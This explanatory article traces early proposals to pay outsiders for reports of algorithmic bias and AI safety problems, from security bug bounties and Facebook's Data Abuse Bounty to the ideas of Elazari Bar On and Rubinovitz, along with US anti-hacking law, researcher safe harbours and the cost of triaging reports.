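# Early proposals for paying outsiders to find bias and safety problems in AI (2018 to 2021)

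## What a bug bounty is, and how bounties reached beyond security flaws

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report flaws in its systems. Companies mostly use bounties to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow. Google has paid for such reports since 2010 and Facebook (now Meta) since 2011. Hundreds of organisations now run bounties, including Starbucks and the US Department of Defense.

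From 2018 to 2021, several people proposed that companies extend bug bounties to artificial intelligence by paying outsiders for evidence that an AI system disadvantages some groups of people or behaves unsafely. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers try out "bias and safety bounties", and Twitter ran a first trial in 2021. The proposals and the trial borrowed from security bounties, and there was some precedent for this, because a few companies had been paying outsiders since about 2016 for reports of harm that involved no security flaw.

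### How a security bounty works

A company starts by publishing the scope of its programme, meaning the systems and kinds of problem for which it will accept reports. Rockstar Games, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, posts its rules on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other companies. Rockstar names the websites and apps that outsiders may test and tells them to use only their own accounts. It refuses reports that depend on tricking its staff, getting into its data centres or flooding a site with traffic until it goes down. Under the June 2025 version of the rules, Rockstar pays $150 to $500 for a low-severity flaw and from $2,500 to $25,000 or more for a critical one, such as a flaw that lets an outsider run code on Rockstar's machines.

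Next, an outsider looks for flaws. Say she buys something from an online shop, opens her invoice, changes one digit in the web address and sees a stranger's invoice. The shop never meant to allow that, so she has found a vulnerability. She writes down the steps, attaches a screenshot and explains that a thief could use the flaw to collect every customer's name and address. In its *Post-Submission Guide*, the platform HackerOne similarly asks reporters for numbered steps that somebody else can repeat and an account of the damage an attacker could realistically do.

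She sends the report privately to the shop. Security people call this coordinated disclosure, which means telling the owner about a flaw first and the public after the owner has had time to fix it.

Incoming reports then go through triage, which sorts them into valid, invalid and duplicate and ranks the valid ones by severity. On HackerOne, either the platform's analysts or the company's own staff triage reports, usually within two to four business days. The company takes another four to ten days to confirm the impact and typically pays about two weeks after the report came in. Most reports earn nothing. Meta had received more than 150,000 by the end of 2021 and had paid for some 7,800 of them, roughly one in nineteen. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting some reports on its open-source software because, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, automated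 tools were producing too many invalid ones.

The size of a bounty depends on the severity of the flaw. GitLab, a company that makes software for storing and building code, describes its program in *HackerOne Process*. Its engineers score each valid report with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula that turns features of a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account first, into a number. That number determines the severity and the award. GitLab pays part of the award at triage for flaws of medium severity or higher, and after 30 days it may pay the rest even if nobody has confirmed the fix. It publishes the details 90 days after it releases the patch.

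Other companies publish less. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* let each company choose one of three settings. Under the default, a report on a repaired flaw becomes public within 30 days of either side asking for disclosure, unless somebody objects. The second setting requires the company's consent, and the third forbids publication. A reporter whose request goes unanswered for 180 days may publish anyway, unless the programme's policy rules it out.

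The company gains many testers and pays only for what they find. The testers gain money and a lawful alternative to selling the flaws. Elazari Bar On (2018) warned in *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties* that testers run a legal risk without a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test within its rules. Testers also build a track record. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that leads to a fix adds seven points to the tester's reputation score, a report with no valid problem subtracts five, and a report that triagers class as spam subtracts ten.

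Platforms such as HackerOne sit between companies and the people who report flaws. HackerOne receives the reports, does much of the first sorting, passes on the money and mediates disputes. Its customers are the companies. In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), an organisation that studies and campaigns against harm from algorithms, concluded that the platforms' business models lead them to favour companies in decisions such as whether a report may become public.

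### Why bias and safety problems fall outside the scope

Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes of an automated system that disadvantage some groups of people. Suppose a bank uses software to spot fraud and freeze suspicious accounts. It has 10,000 honest customers, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. The software wrongly freezes 180 accounts in group A, which is 2 per cent, and 80 in group B, which is 8 per cent. The bank can truthfully report an overall error rate of 2.6 per cent for honest customers (260 in 10,000), even though those in group B are four times as likely as those in group A to have their accounts frozen.

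A woman in group B whose account freezes knows only that the software made a mistake about her. Someone has to compare many accounts to see the bias. Brundage and colleagues cite a real case, in which Ziad Obermeyer and others needed significant analysis and resources to find racial bias in a widely used health-care algorithm that affected millions of patients.

An AI safety problem is unsafe behaviour by an AI system, whether or not anybody attacks it. One common cause is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is used and those in its training data. Suppose a carmaker trains a pedestrian detector on film of dry, sunny streets. It misses 1 pedestrian in 100 on more film of the same kind, but in its first snowy winter the same software misses 20 in 100. Brundage and colleagues name robustness to such shifts as one property that a safety bounty could test.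 Another is safe exploration, the ability of a system that learns by trial and error to avoid dangerous trials.

HackerOne defines a vulnerability as a software bug that would let an attacker perform "an action in violation of an expressed security policy". The bank's problem and the carmaker's don't meet this definition. No one is attacking the bank, and its software, like the pedestrian detector, runs as its engineers built it, on the data they gave it.

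Such a report would be unlikely to qualify under the rules of actual programmes. Rockstar expects every reporter to explain how a malicious user could benefit from the problem, but no malicious user benefits from the frozen accounts. GitLab closes reports about features that work as intended and pays nothing for them. On HackerOne, "spam" covers any report that does not describe a legitimate security vulnerability. Someone who sent a careful statistical study of the bank's errors to its security bounty would therefore risk losing ten points of reputation under a strict reading of the rules. A sympathetic triager would more likely mark the study as informative, which would leave the sender's reputation unchanged but earn no money.

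In 2020, Brundage and colleagues found no formal process for people unconnected to an AI developer to look for bias and safety problems and report them. Consumers who noticed such problems had gone to the press or to social media.

But each company decides what its bounty covers. HackerOne's definition excludes some weaknesses "unless the Security Team says otherwise", and by 2018 a few companies had begun to make such exceptions.

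### Facebook's Data Abuse Bounty

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The developer of a personality quiz had collected the data through the access Facebook then gave to outside apps, and had passed it on against Facebook's rules. Because nobody had broken into Facebook, its security bounty would not have paid a member of the consultancy's staff who came forward earlier.

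Facebook opened the Data Abuse Bounty on 10 April 2018, the same week its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the US Congress. BetaNews' *Facebook launches Data Abuse Bounty with rewards of up to $40,000* (2018) interpreted the timing as an attempt to curry favour. In *Data Abuse Bounty*, Greene, Facebook's head of product security, offered to reward people with first-hand knowledge and proof that an app on Facebook's platform had collected people's data and transferred it to somebody else for sale, theft, scams or political influence. If Facebook confirmed the abuse, it would shut down the app, sue the buyer or seller if necessary, pay the reporter and alert the people it believed to be affected.

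The main conditions were narrow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Facebook Launches Data Abuse Bounty Program*, a case had to involve more than 10,000 users and show definite abuse, not just data collection, and Facebook must not have known of it already. According to HotHardware's *Facebook Offers $40,000 Bounty To Unearth Widespread Data Abuse Violations*, people reporting abuse could use only information they could legally access, and Facebook did not pay for reports of automated scraping or malware at that stage.

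The demand for first-hand knowledge changes who can take part. A security researcher at home can test a website, but she cannot see what a quiz company does with the files it has copied. The company's current and former employees can, as can the firms that buy from it or sell to it. In practice, Facebook's offer was closer to a reward for whistleblowers than a prize for hackers. The rule on legal access could also have excluded some of these people, since an employee's contract may well forbid taking the proof home.

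Facebook's new programme offered at least $500 for cases that met the user threshold, according to SecurityWeek and Fortune (2018). Headlines gave $40,000 as the top reward, which was slightly misleading. Greene had written that there was no maximum, and that high-impact *bug* reports had earned as much as $40,000. That figure described past payments from Facebook's security programme, whereas the new programme had opened that day and had not yet paid anyone.

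Meta still runs the bounty. Under the terms in its *Data Abuse Bounty program*, last updated in July 2024, Meta vets a submission, investigates, and acts against the app before it pays. The action can include a forensic audit at the offices of the company that bought or sold the data. Meta warns that an investigation may well take several months or longer. Someone checking a security report can repeat its steps in an afternoon, but in a data abuse case Meta's staff have to establish what another company did, perhaps in another country.

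The average rewards vary a lot by type of case. Meta lists an average of $1,600 for reports of misused data that an app obtained through Facebook's official interface for developers, and $500 for reports of apps that leak or misuse access tokens, the digital keys that let an app act for a user. The average is $37,250 for reports of abuse through third-party code, such as when somebody pays developers to build data-gathering software into their apps. The list doesn't include the number of reports behind each average, so it is unclear how many have succeeded.

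### Google, Rockstar and the scraping bounty

Greene called the Data Abuse Bounty the first of its kind. It may have been the first to cover conduct by outside app developers, but Google had been paying for reports of problems other than security flaws for longer. In *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse*, published on 15 August, Brown and Henson (2018) wrote that for two years Google had rewarded some reports that were "not strictly security vulnerabilities". These reports described ways of getting past the company's defences against abuse, fraud and spam. Google now formally invited them, giving examples such as bypassing account recovery on a large scale, getting around restrictions on the use and sharing of content, and buying things from Google without paying. A single spam email or offensive post did not count. Google wanted methods, and its working test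 was whether a report tended to lead to a change in a product's code rather than the removal of one item. Its Trust & Safety staff, who specialise in abuse, judged the reports.

Two years later, Henson and Hupa (2020), in *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers*, reported that outsiders had helped identify more than 750 previously unknown risks, about one a day, and announced an increase in the top reward from $5,000 to $13,337. One researcher, Martin Vigo, had shown how an attacker might work out the phone numbers and PINs that let people dial in to Google Meet calls. Google's panel judges impact by the severity of a problem and the number of users it affects. Counting affected users is sensible for fraud but awkward for bias. By that count, the invented bank's software does more harm in group A, where it froze 180 accounts, than in group B, where it froze 80.

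Google also copied the Facebook idea more directly. *Expanding bug bounties on Google Play* (Bacchus, Porst and Mutchler, 2019), published on 29 August 2019, announced the Developer Data Protection Reward Program, which Google ran with HackerOne. The program paid for verifiable and unambiguous evidence that an Android app, a Chrome extension or a project with access to Google accounts was abusing user data in breach of Google's policies. Google would remove the offending app or extension from its store. Google published no table of rewards but said a single report could earn up to $50,000.

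Rockstar's reward comes closest to the later proposals for AI because it concerns an automated system's mistakes about people. Players of *Grand Theft Auto Online* sometimes complain that Rockstar has wrongly suspended them for cheating. Rockstar offers $10,000 to anyone who can identify a "reproducible incorrect ban", one that the anti-cheat system imposes on an honest player and that the same steps will trigger again. PC Gamer's *Rockstar is offering cash rewards for finding Red Dead Online security flaws* suggests that the offer dates from about November 2018, and Evans (2019) reprinted the full terms a year later in *Rockstar Games launches new HackerOne program*. Rockstar listed the causes that players suspected, such as programs that display the frame rate on screen, mass complaints from other players, and cheaters who give people unwanted money. It said it did not believe any of them.

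By June 2025 Rockstar had extended the offer to a second game, *Red Dead Online*, and still said it had found no evidence for the players' claims. Apparently nobody had collected the money in more than six years. This is some evidence that the system rarely errs in a way that anyone can repeat, but not much. Rockstar will not review complaints about existing bans, though banned players have the best reason to suspect a mistake. Everyone else has to be invited to a private programme and experiment on their own account, and if the experiment gets them banned without proving a mistake, the ban stands. Even a successful claim would establish only that the system makes a certain mistake, and Rockstar offers nothing on whether it makes that mistake more often about some groups of players than others.

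On 15 December 2021 Meta extended its bug bounty to scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, which Facebook had left out in 2018. A private track paid for bugs that let scrapers get around Meta's limits and gather data on a greater scale than the product intended. It was open at first only to researchers with a high standing in Meta's loyalty scheme. A second part of the offer rewarded people who found unprotected or openly public sets of at least 100,000 Facebook user records containing details such as phone numbers, home addresses or political affiliation. Meta pays rewards for scraped data sets to a charity the finder chooses. A cash payment might tempt someone to scrape the data, post it and then report it.

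### A breach that somebody could prove

Each of these companies had written a rule before it offered any money, and reporters had to prove a breach of it. Facebook and Google had policies on what app developers may do with user data. Google had also set the limits that abusers were getting around, and Meta had set the limits on scraping. Rockstar's terms of service define the cheating for which it bans people, so banning someone who kept to the terms is a mistake by the company's own standard. The AJL adds the case of Correlium, a company that sells virtual phones for security testing. Correlium set up a programme for mobile software with weaker privacy protection than its vendor claimed, so the vendor's own advertising served as the rule.

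With a rule in place, triage could work much as it does for security flaws. A Facebook investigator had to find out whether someone had sold people's data to a political consultancy, but did not have to decide whether doing so was wrong.

The invented bank has no such rule. A reporter can show it the two groups' error rates of 2 per cent and 8 per cent, and the bank can reply that it applies one threshold to everybody and that its overall error rate is low. Both replies are true, but neither settles whether the gap is acceptable. Measures of fairness differ widely between machine learning, philosophy and law, as Brundage and colleagues note, so a triager would have to pick one before she could call the report valid. If the bank had publicly promised that no group's error rate would exceed another's by more than one percentage point, these figures would prove a breach. The carmaker's equivalent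 would be a published statement of the weather in which its detector works and how many pedestrians it may miss.

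## Amit Elazari Bar On's proposal: legal permission and a market for algorithm auditors

In 2018 Amit Elazari Bar On, then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that US anti-hacking law put algorithm auditors at risk, and that companies could remove the risk by offering bug bounties for bias. Auditors feed a system chosen inputs and compare the outputs to see how it treats people. The invented bank can measure the gap between its two error rates from its own records, but an outsider has to run an audit.

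That May, Elazari Bar On set out the idea in an article for Motherboard, *Vice* magazine's technology site. She called it the "Algorithmic Bug Bounty" and meant it to cover both biased and deceptive algorithms. In August she gave a talk on it, *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, at HotSec, a security workshop in Baltimore.

### Fake accounts and scraping

Suppose a researcher suspects that a hiring site ranks women below equally qualified men. Real candidates differ in too many ways for her to tell from their rankings, so she creates 100 pairs of fake profiles with matching experience, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. Auditors call these invented users sock puppets. She then searches the site as an employer would and uses a program to record the order in which the candidates appear, which is a form of scraping. If the man comes first in 80 of the 100 pairs, she has strong evidence,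 because a site that ignored gender would favour men that heavily less than once in a million tries.

Housing discrimination testers do something similar in person. Two testers who differ only in race apply for the same flat to see whether race affects the landlord's answers.

Websites commonly forbid both sock puppets and scraping. On her HotSec slides, Elazari Bar On quoted three rules from Facebook's terms of service that barred users from collecting content by automated means without permission, giving false personal information, or opening more than one personal account. An audit like the one above would break all three.

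Auditors who broke a site's rules risked losing their accounts, but the larger danger came from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. It makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access that the owner allows. If a site's terms of service set the limits of that access, breaking them is a federal crime. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for private financial gain.

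### The ruling in Sandvig v. Sessions

Elazari Bar On pointed to *Sandvig v. Sessions*, a 2018 decision by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Four professors and the publisher of the news site *The Intercept* had sued the government in 2016 because the audits they planned would break websites' terms. Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios were writing bots that would browse property sites, each behaving in ways that correlate with a particular race, and record which homes each one was shown. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove wanted to test hiring sites with invented employers and job seekers. They planned to title each vacancy "This is not a real job, do not apply" and to delete everything afterwards.

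The government replied that nobody needed to fear prosecution over harmless breaches, and a senior official swore that he did not expect charges on facts like these. Judge John Bates was not persuaded, answering that "many things that we do not expect in fact come to pass". The Justice Department's written policy said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" in such cases, and prosecutors had brought charges in one before.

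Bates then had to decide what the Act forbids. Three federal appeals courts had held that it covers only people who obtain information they have no right to see, and three others had held that it sometimes covers people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Bates took the narrower view, so he considered which information the professors would reach, not their purpose or method. Scraping a page that any visitor can read was therefore not a crime under the Act, and neither was using a bot, which only does faster what a person could do by hand. Wilson and Mislove's fake accounts did fall within the Act, because they would open pages that the sites kept for account holders. But Bates let the two men argue that punishing them would violate their right to free speech, since the government had offered no evidence that prosecuting people for harmless false profiles would prevent theft or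 trespass.

Two months later, Elazari Bar On wrote that anti-hacking laws "actually prevent" auditors from finding out what is inside an algorithm. This overstated the problem, because the judge had just cleared most of what the professors planned to do. Her worry was still reasonable. A trial judge's reading does not bind other courts, and using sock puppets could still be a crime under this judge's reading. Website owners can also bring civil suits under the Act, and she wrote that auditors risked cease-and-desist letters for their work. She knew the case well, since she was then drafting a paper about auditing with Wilson and the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami.

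### A contract in place of a new statute

Security researchers had faced legal risk under the same Act for decades. Companies had addressed that risk by contract, and Elazari Bar On proposed that they do the same for algorithm audits.

The Act punishes access that a computer's owner has not authorised, so the owner can remove the offence by authorising the access. A security bounty does this when its terms set out which systems outsiders may test and how. A tester who follows the terms has permission, without any change to the law by Congress. The hiring site could likewise use its terms to allow each auditor 200 invented profiles, require auditors to label fake vacancies and delete them later, and promise not to sue anyone who complied. Legal scholars call this kind of rule-making by contract private ordering, and Elazari Bar On examined bug bounties as a case of it in *Private Ordering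 Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2018).

Elazari Bar On's proposal was attractive because it could take effect quickly. She expected no legal reform soon, and the security market was already working within existing law. A month after Facebook opened its Data Abuse Bounty, she noted that privacy bounties were appearing too.

Legal permission makes an audit safer but doesn't give anyone a reason to spend weeks on one. To attract auditors, Elazari Bar On relied on money and reputation, which had drawn thousands of hackers into security bounties. She hoped they would create a new profession of "algorithmic auditors", and one aim on her HotSec slides was to build a workforce and teaching materials for it. She also borrowed the open-source maxim that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, and assumed it holds for bias. Ordinary users would take part alongside the professionals by reporting decisions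 that struck them as unfair or deceptive.

Smaller firms would need help, since a company with 50 employees probably has no lawyer to draft testing terms or statistician to check an auditor's figures. Elazari Bar On expected intermediaries to emerge that would do for bias roughly what HackerOne does for security, so that small and medium-sized businesses could adopt the scheme. Someone would also have to write standards and best practices.

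She suggested that companies start small, with either an unpaid programme or a private bounty. An unpaid programme would resemble the coordinated disclosure programmes through which many firms accept security reports without offering a reward. It would give auditors a place to send reports and, if the company wrote the terms well, legal protection. In a private bounty, the company would invite a few outside researchers to test the system, which would limit the number of reports while staff learned how to judge them.

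She admitted that this would take years. Laws would have to change before a "bias bug" cost a company as much as a massive data breach, and until then the rewards for finding bias bugs would be lower than those for finding security bugs.

Elazari Bar On wrote that only a market could spread crowd-based auditing through the private sector, and acknowledged that this market would stay small until legislators made bias expensive. Companies can give auditors permission by contract without any action by Congress, but what they will pay for a bias report depends on what bias costs them. Much of that cost comes from discrimination law, regulators and courts.

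### Users as auditors

Some evidence on what users could contribute comes from a study she co-wrote, *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019). It examined the algorithm that the review site Yelp uses to hide reviews it suspects of being fake. Yelp shows a hidden review to its author as if everyone could see it. The researchers analysed 458 forum posts by 242 users and interviewed 15 more, of whom only three had known that Yelp filtered reviews.

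On the forums, users compared cases, proposed theories of how the filter worked and argued over them. The study describes this as a collective audit that users ran without a researcher coordinating it. Eslami and colleagues also suggested giving people a way to report bias directly to the platform. Platforms could reward these reports and protect the people who make them from anti-hacking law, as in a bug bounty.

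Two users made a complaint that an engineer might miss, arguing that identical treatment hurt some businesses more than others. A sculptor who takes three jobs a month gets few reviews, so losing one to the filter does far more damage than it would to a busy restaurant.

Other complaints were probably wrong. Many business owners believed that Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission received nearly 700 reports accusing the company of manipulating its filter to sell advertisements. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant difference between the ratings of filtered reviews for advertisers and for other businesses. A Yelp bounty would surely have attracted this accusation many times, and only Yelp had the data to settle it.

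Users' views of the algorithm also tended to match their interests. Business owners were more likely than others to attack it, while members with Yelp's "elite" status, whose reviews it rarely filtered, tended to defend it. Reports would thus come mostly from people who had lost something. That would help in finding harm, but whoever triaged the reports would have to expect some from people who were only unhappy with the result.

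The researchers also faced the legal problem. Yelp's official interface for developers left out filtered reviews, so they scraped those reviews. They had messaged 134 Yelp users to find interviewees when Yelp took the messages for advertising and asked them to stop.

Other researchers were considering bounties for social media at the same time. On 14 June 2018 the research institute Data & Society held a small session in New York, *Bug Bounties and Beyond*, with Ryan Ellis of Northeastern University. Ellis studied the history of bug bounties and the difficulties they create for the people who work in them. The organisers planned to use his research to discuss whether similar schemes could uncover "bugs" in how social media platforms work. His interest in labour suggests a problem for auditors. If the researcher with 200 profiles finds that the hiring site treats men and women alike, the finding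 is valuable, but a bounty would pay her nothing.

### The limits of permission by contract

A contract protects auditors only at companies that choose to offer one. A hiring site that suspects its rankings would look bad in an audit has a strong reason not to offer one, and an auditor who tests it anyway faces the same legal risk as the four professors.

Companies that do opt in write the terms themselves. Elazari Bar On wanted a market "free from capture and corporate corruption", but she did not explain how it would stay that way when the company being tested decides what auditors may do and whether they may publish. The professors in *Sandvig* had complained about websites that required advance permission for research and banned visitors from disparaging the site, and a company could put both conditions into a bounty.

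In *Hacking the Law*, Elazari (2018) reported a survey of security bounties in which companies and platforms sometimes shifted the risk of civil and criminal liability onto hackers instead of authorising their access. Bad terms might leave a tester worse off than no bounty at all, because testing for a reward is arguably acting for private financial gain, which raises the maximum sentence under the Act. She had already urged ethical hackers to unite and negotiate for better terms. Thousands of hackers worked for bounties and could at least try this, but algorithm auditors in 2018 were mostly scattered academics and journalists with much less bargaining power.

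A company can also waive only its own rights. The invented bank, for example, could not authorize an auditor to open 200 accounts under false names, because US law requires banks to verify their customers' identities. She would have to recruit real customers and compare their experiences.

### How the law has moved since 2018

US law has moved mostly in the auditors' favour. By 2020 only Wilson and Mislove's claim about fake accounts was left in the *Sandvig* case. They had secured funding and ethics approval, and they named LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor among the sites they might test. Mislove testified that he worried he might be exposing his students to prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. Two years earlier he had read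 the Act as covering fake accounts. Because the professors' plans did not violate the Act under the new ruling, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free-speech question. Website owners could still sue people who broke their terms, as DisputeSoft, a firm that advises on software litigation, pointed out.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act's scope nationwide. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if his reason was improper. In its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had brought the *Sandvig* case, interpreted the decision to mean that breaking a website's terms is not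 enough to create liability under the Act. That interpretation went slightly too far, because the Court left open in a footnote whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether it takes a technical barrier such as a password.

The Justice Department rewrote its charging policy in May 2022, partly in response to *Van Buren*, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The department's announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, describes two protections. Under the first, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which the department defines as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". Under the second, some conduct does not justify federal charges by itself, including "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites", which is almost exactly what the professors planned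 to do.

The researcher with 200 sock puppets is now unlikely to face federal charges, but the policy binds only federal prosecutors. Krebs on Security, a news site, reported legal experts' warnings that researchers cannot use the policy as a defence in court and that it does not protect them from civil suits.

The first protection covers security researchers who get past a technical barrier in good faith, but not people who do the same to measure bias, because bias is not a security flaw. The second covers little more than broken terms. In January 2022 the AJL had asked for greater protection for outside research on algorithmic harms, as Smith (2022) reported in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, and the policy issued four months later met only part of that request. In *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne urged the department to cover good-faith tests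 for bias, discrimination and other non-security harms. In October 2025 the company complained to the White House's science office, in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that no action had followed. HackerOne sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in the change, but its reading of the policy's text is correct.

Copyright law raised a similar question. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have had an exemption since 2015, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to create one for research on AI bias and trustworthiness. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, wrote that the refusal still helped auditors somewhat. Part of the reasoning for it was that many common methods, such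 as opening a new account after a ban or writing prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions, do not violate section 1201.

### Whether safe harbours now cover research on bias

With the criminal risk much smaller, a company's promise matters mainly for lawsuits and lost accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments, one to protect good-faith research from legal action and one not to close researchers' accounts over it. The paper also objected that Meta and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserved sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that few companies actively protected outside researchers.

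The typical safe harbour in 2025 did not mention bias. IBM (2025) protects people who test in good faith for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which is nearly the Justice Department's wording. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, likewise covers tests done solely to find a reportable vulnerability. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems. Anthropic's channel, Google's and one of OpenAI's two accepted only vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's other channel took reports of safety incidents. Even after careful reading, the researchers often found it unclear what a channel would accept.

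On 20 January 2026, HackerOne introduced a broader standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support a researcher whom somebody else sues over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026). The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a hiring site that rents its ranking software from a supplier might not be able to offer it for the rankings.

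This is close to what Elazari Bar On proposed in 2018, including the exemption from terms of service that auditors need to use sock puppets and scraping. It probably covers bias, because HackerOne's guide, *Safe Harbor*, lists "unintended outputs" among the things researchers may test for, and the company had lobbied for two years to protect bias research. But the guide's summary does not mention bias, so a cautious auditor would ask first. HackerOne also advises that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, which addresses the objection to Meta's and Anthropic's terms.

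Adoption is voluntary. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to select the AI version themselves.

The new safe harbour also does not change any programme's scope. If the hiring site adopted it, the researcher could probably run her 200 profiles without fear of a lawsuit from the site, but the site would owe her nothing for the result unless it also decided to pay for reports of bias.

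## JB Rubinovitz's proposal: paying users who report bias to the company

In August 2018 JB Rubinovitz published a short blog post, *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, urging companies to pay people who report bias in their AI systems, an arrangement Rubinovitz called a "bias bounty". Elazari Bar On had started from the legal risk to auditors, while Rubinovitz started from the people harmed by biased systems and wanted them to be rewarded for the effort of complaining.

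Rubinovitz objected to a recurring pattern in which a company releases a biased system, somebody soon notices the bias, and the only consequence is bad press. The people harmed rarely attract enough coverage to win an apology or a fix, and nobody pays them for reporting the problem. Rubinovitz thought this pattern was bad for developers too. They are usually a small, homogeneous group with no clear guidelines on bias, and their employer may even penalise them for spending time on it.

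Rubinovitz proposed that companies pay people who reported bias directly to them, as some already did for security flaws. Rubinovitz thought this was reasonable to ask of at least the large companies that ran security bounties, since they already had a way to receive and pay for reports.

### What a report might earn

Rubinovitz did not propose a price for a bias report but listed what companies paid for reports of security flaws. The average company on HackerOne paid $100 to $1,000. Facebook paid at least $500 a report, and a total of $880,000 in 2017. Google paid between $100 and $31,337 a report, and a total of $3 million in 2016.

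The totals look less generous given how many people tried to earn a reward. According to SecurityWeek's *Facebook Paid $880,000 in Bug Bounties in 2017*, Facebook received more than 12,000 reports that year and found just over 400 of them valid, with an average reward of almost $1,900. Fortune (2017) reported that Google's $3 million went to roughly 350 researchers in more than 1,000 rewards. The largest was about $100,000, so Rubinovitz's range left out Google's biggest payments.

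These prices are for discovery, but Rubinovitz also wanted to compensate people for their labour. The two aims conflict when several people report the same problem, because security programmes generally pay the first reporter and treat the rest as duplicates. The invented bank wrongly froze the accounts of 180 honest customers in group A and 80 in group B. If one in ten of them complained, the bank would receive 18 complaints from group A and 8 from group B. Group B has a tenth of the customers, so if the software had treated the groups alike, only two or three of those 26 complaints would have come from group B. The eight complaints suggest bias only when taken together. A triager who followed security practice would pay at most one person in group B, though the other seven did the same work and supplied most of the evidence.

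The count is only a clue, because people in one group may be more willing to complain than people in the other. The bank would still have to check its own records.

### Where the form sits and who makes companies offer it

Rubinovitz considered putting the report form inside the application (perhaps under "help"), on a separate web page run by the company, or in an independent marketplace where companies would share their biased models. Rubinovitz thought the first two were most likely, with the in-app form for phone users and the web page for everyone else. The in-app form is better for reaching the people Rubinovitz had in mind, most of whom have probably never heard of HackerOne.

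OpenAI tried something similar when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users could report harmful or untruthful answers through a form in the chat interface and could win a prize for doing so. The *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) offered up to twenty people $500 each in credits for OpenAI's programming interface. The credits could not be exchanged for cash, so they were worth little to anyone who did not write software. A third of each entry's score depended on how novel the feedback was or how much OpenAI learned from it about the system, which favoured discovery over compensation.

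Rubinovitz suggested that companies might adopt bounties voluntarily, because they liked the idea or wanted to avoid eventual government intervention. Otherwise governments could require bounties, most easily for software that they used themselves. Neither route has led to wide adoption. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found that Twitter was still the only company to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool. The British government and the US standards agency NIST have recommended bias bounties but not required them. In 2024 the US Department of Defense paid members of the public to find bias in a language model, which comes close to Rubinovitz's second route, though the department organised the contest itself.

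### The cost of reading reports

Rubinovitz conceded that false reports, and the number of people needed to sort them, were possibly the most cited problem with security bounties. Rubinovitz thought companies that build content-ranking software should be able to handle the reports, but was less confident that they would hire the staff, since they were notorious for not employing people to talk to paying customers. However, press pressure had recently led YouTube and Facebook to hire more moderators.

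Meta's security programme gives an idea of the work involved. In 2021 Meta received around 25,000 reports, paid for just over 800 and awarded $2.3 million. Its staff handled about 30 reports for each one that earned a reward, and the average reward was a little under $2,900. If each report took half an hour to sort and staff time cost $100 an hour, sorting would have taken 12,500 hours, the work of about seven people for a year, and cost $1.25 million. That is roughly $1,500 per rewarded report, on top of the reward itself.

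The ratio can improve. Meta reported receiving nearly 10,000 reports and giving nearly 600 rewards in 2024, or about 17 reports per reward (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). For 2025, it reported around 13,000 reports and almost 800 rewards, or about 16 per reward (Meta, 2025). Meta gave about as many rewards in 2025 as in 2021, so the improvement since 2021 came almost entirely from fewer reports earning nothing.

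A bias report would probably cost more to sort than a security report. A triager can follow the steps in a security report and see whether the stranger's invoice appears. For a frozen account, she has to find comparable customers, compare how the software treated them, and judge whether any gap is larger than chance would produce. If this took three hours, and the bank also received 30 reports for each one it rewarded, it would spend about $9,000 on sorting for every reward. That is eighteen times a reward of $500, which is in the middle of the HackerOne range. The three hours are a guess, but even at one hour, sorting would cost six times as much as the reward. Whether a company can afford the scheme is therefore likely to depend more on staff time than on rewards.

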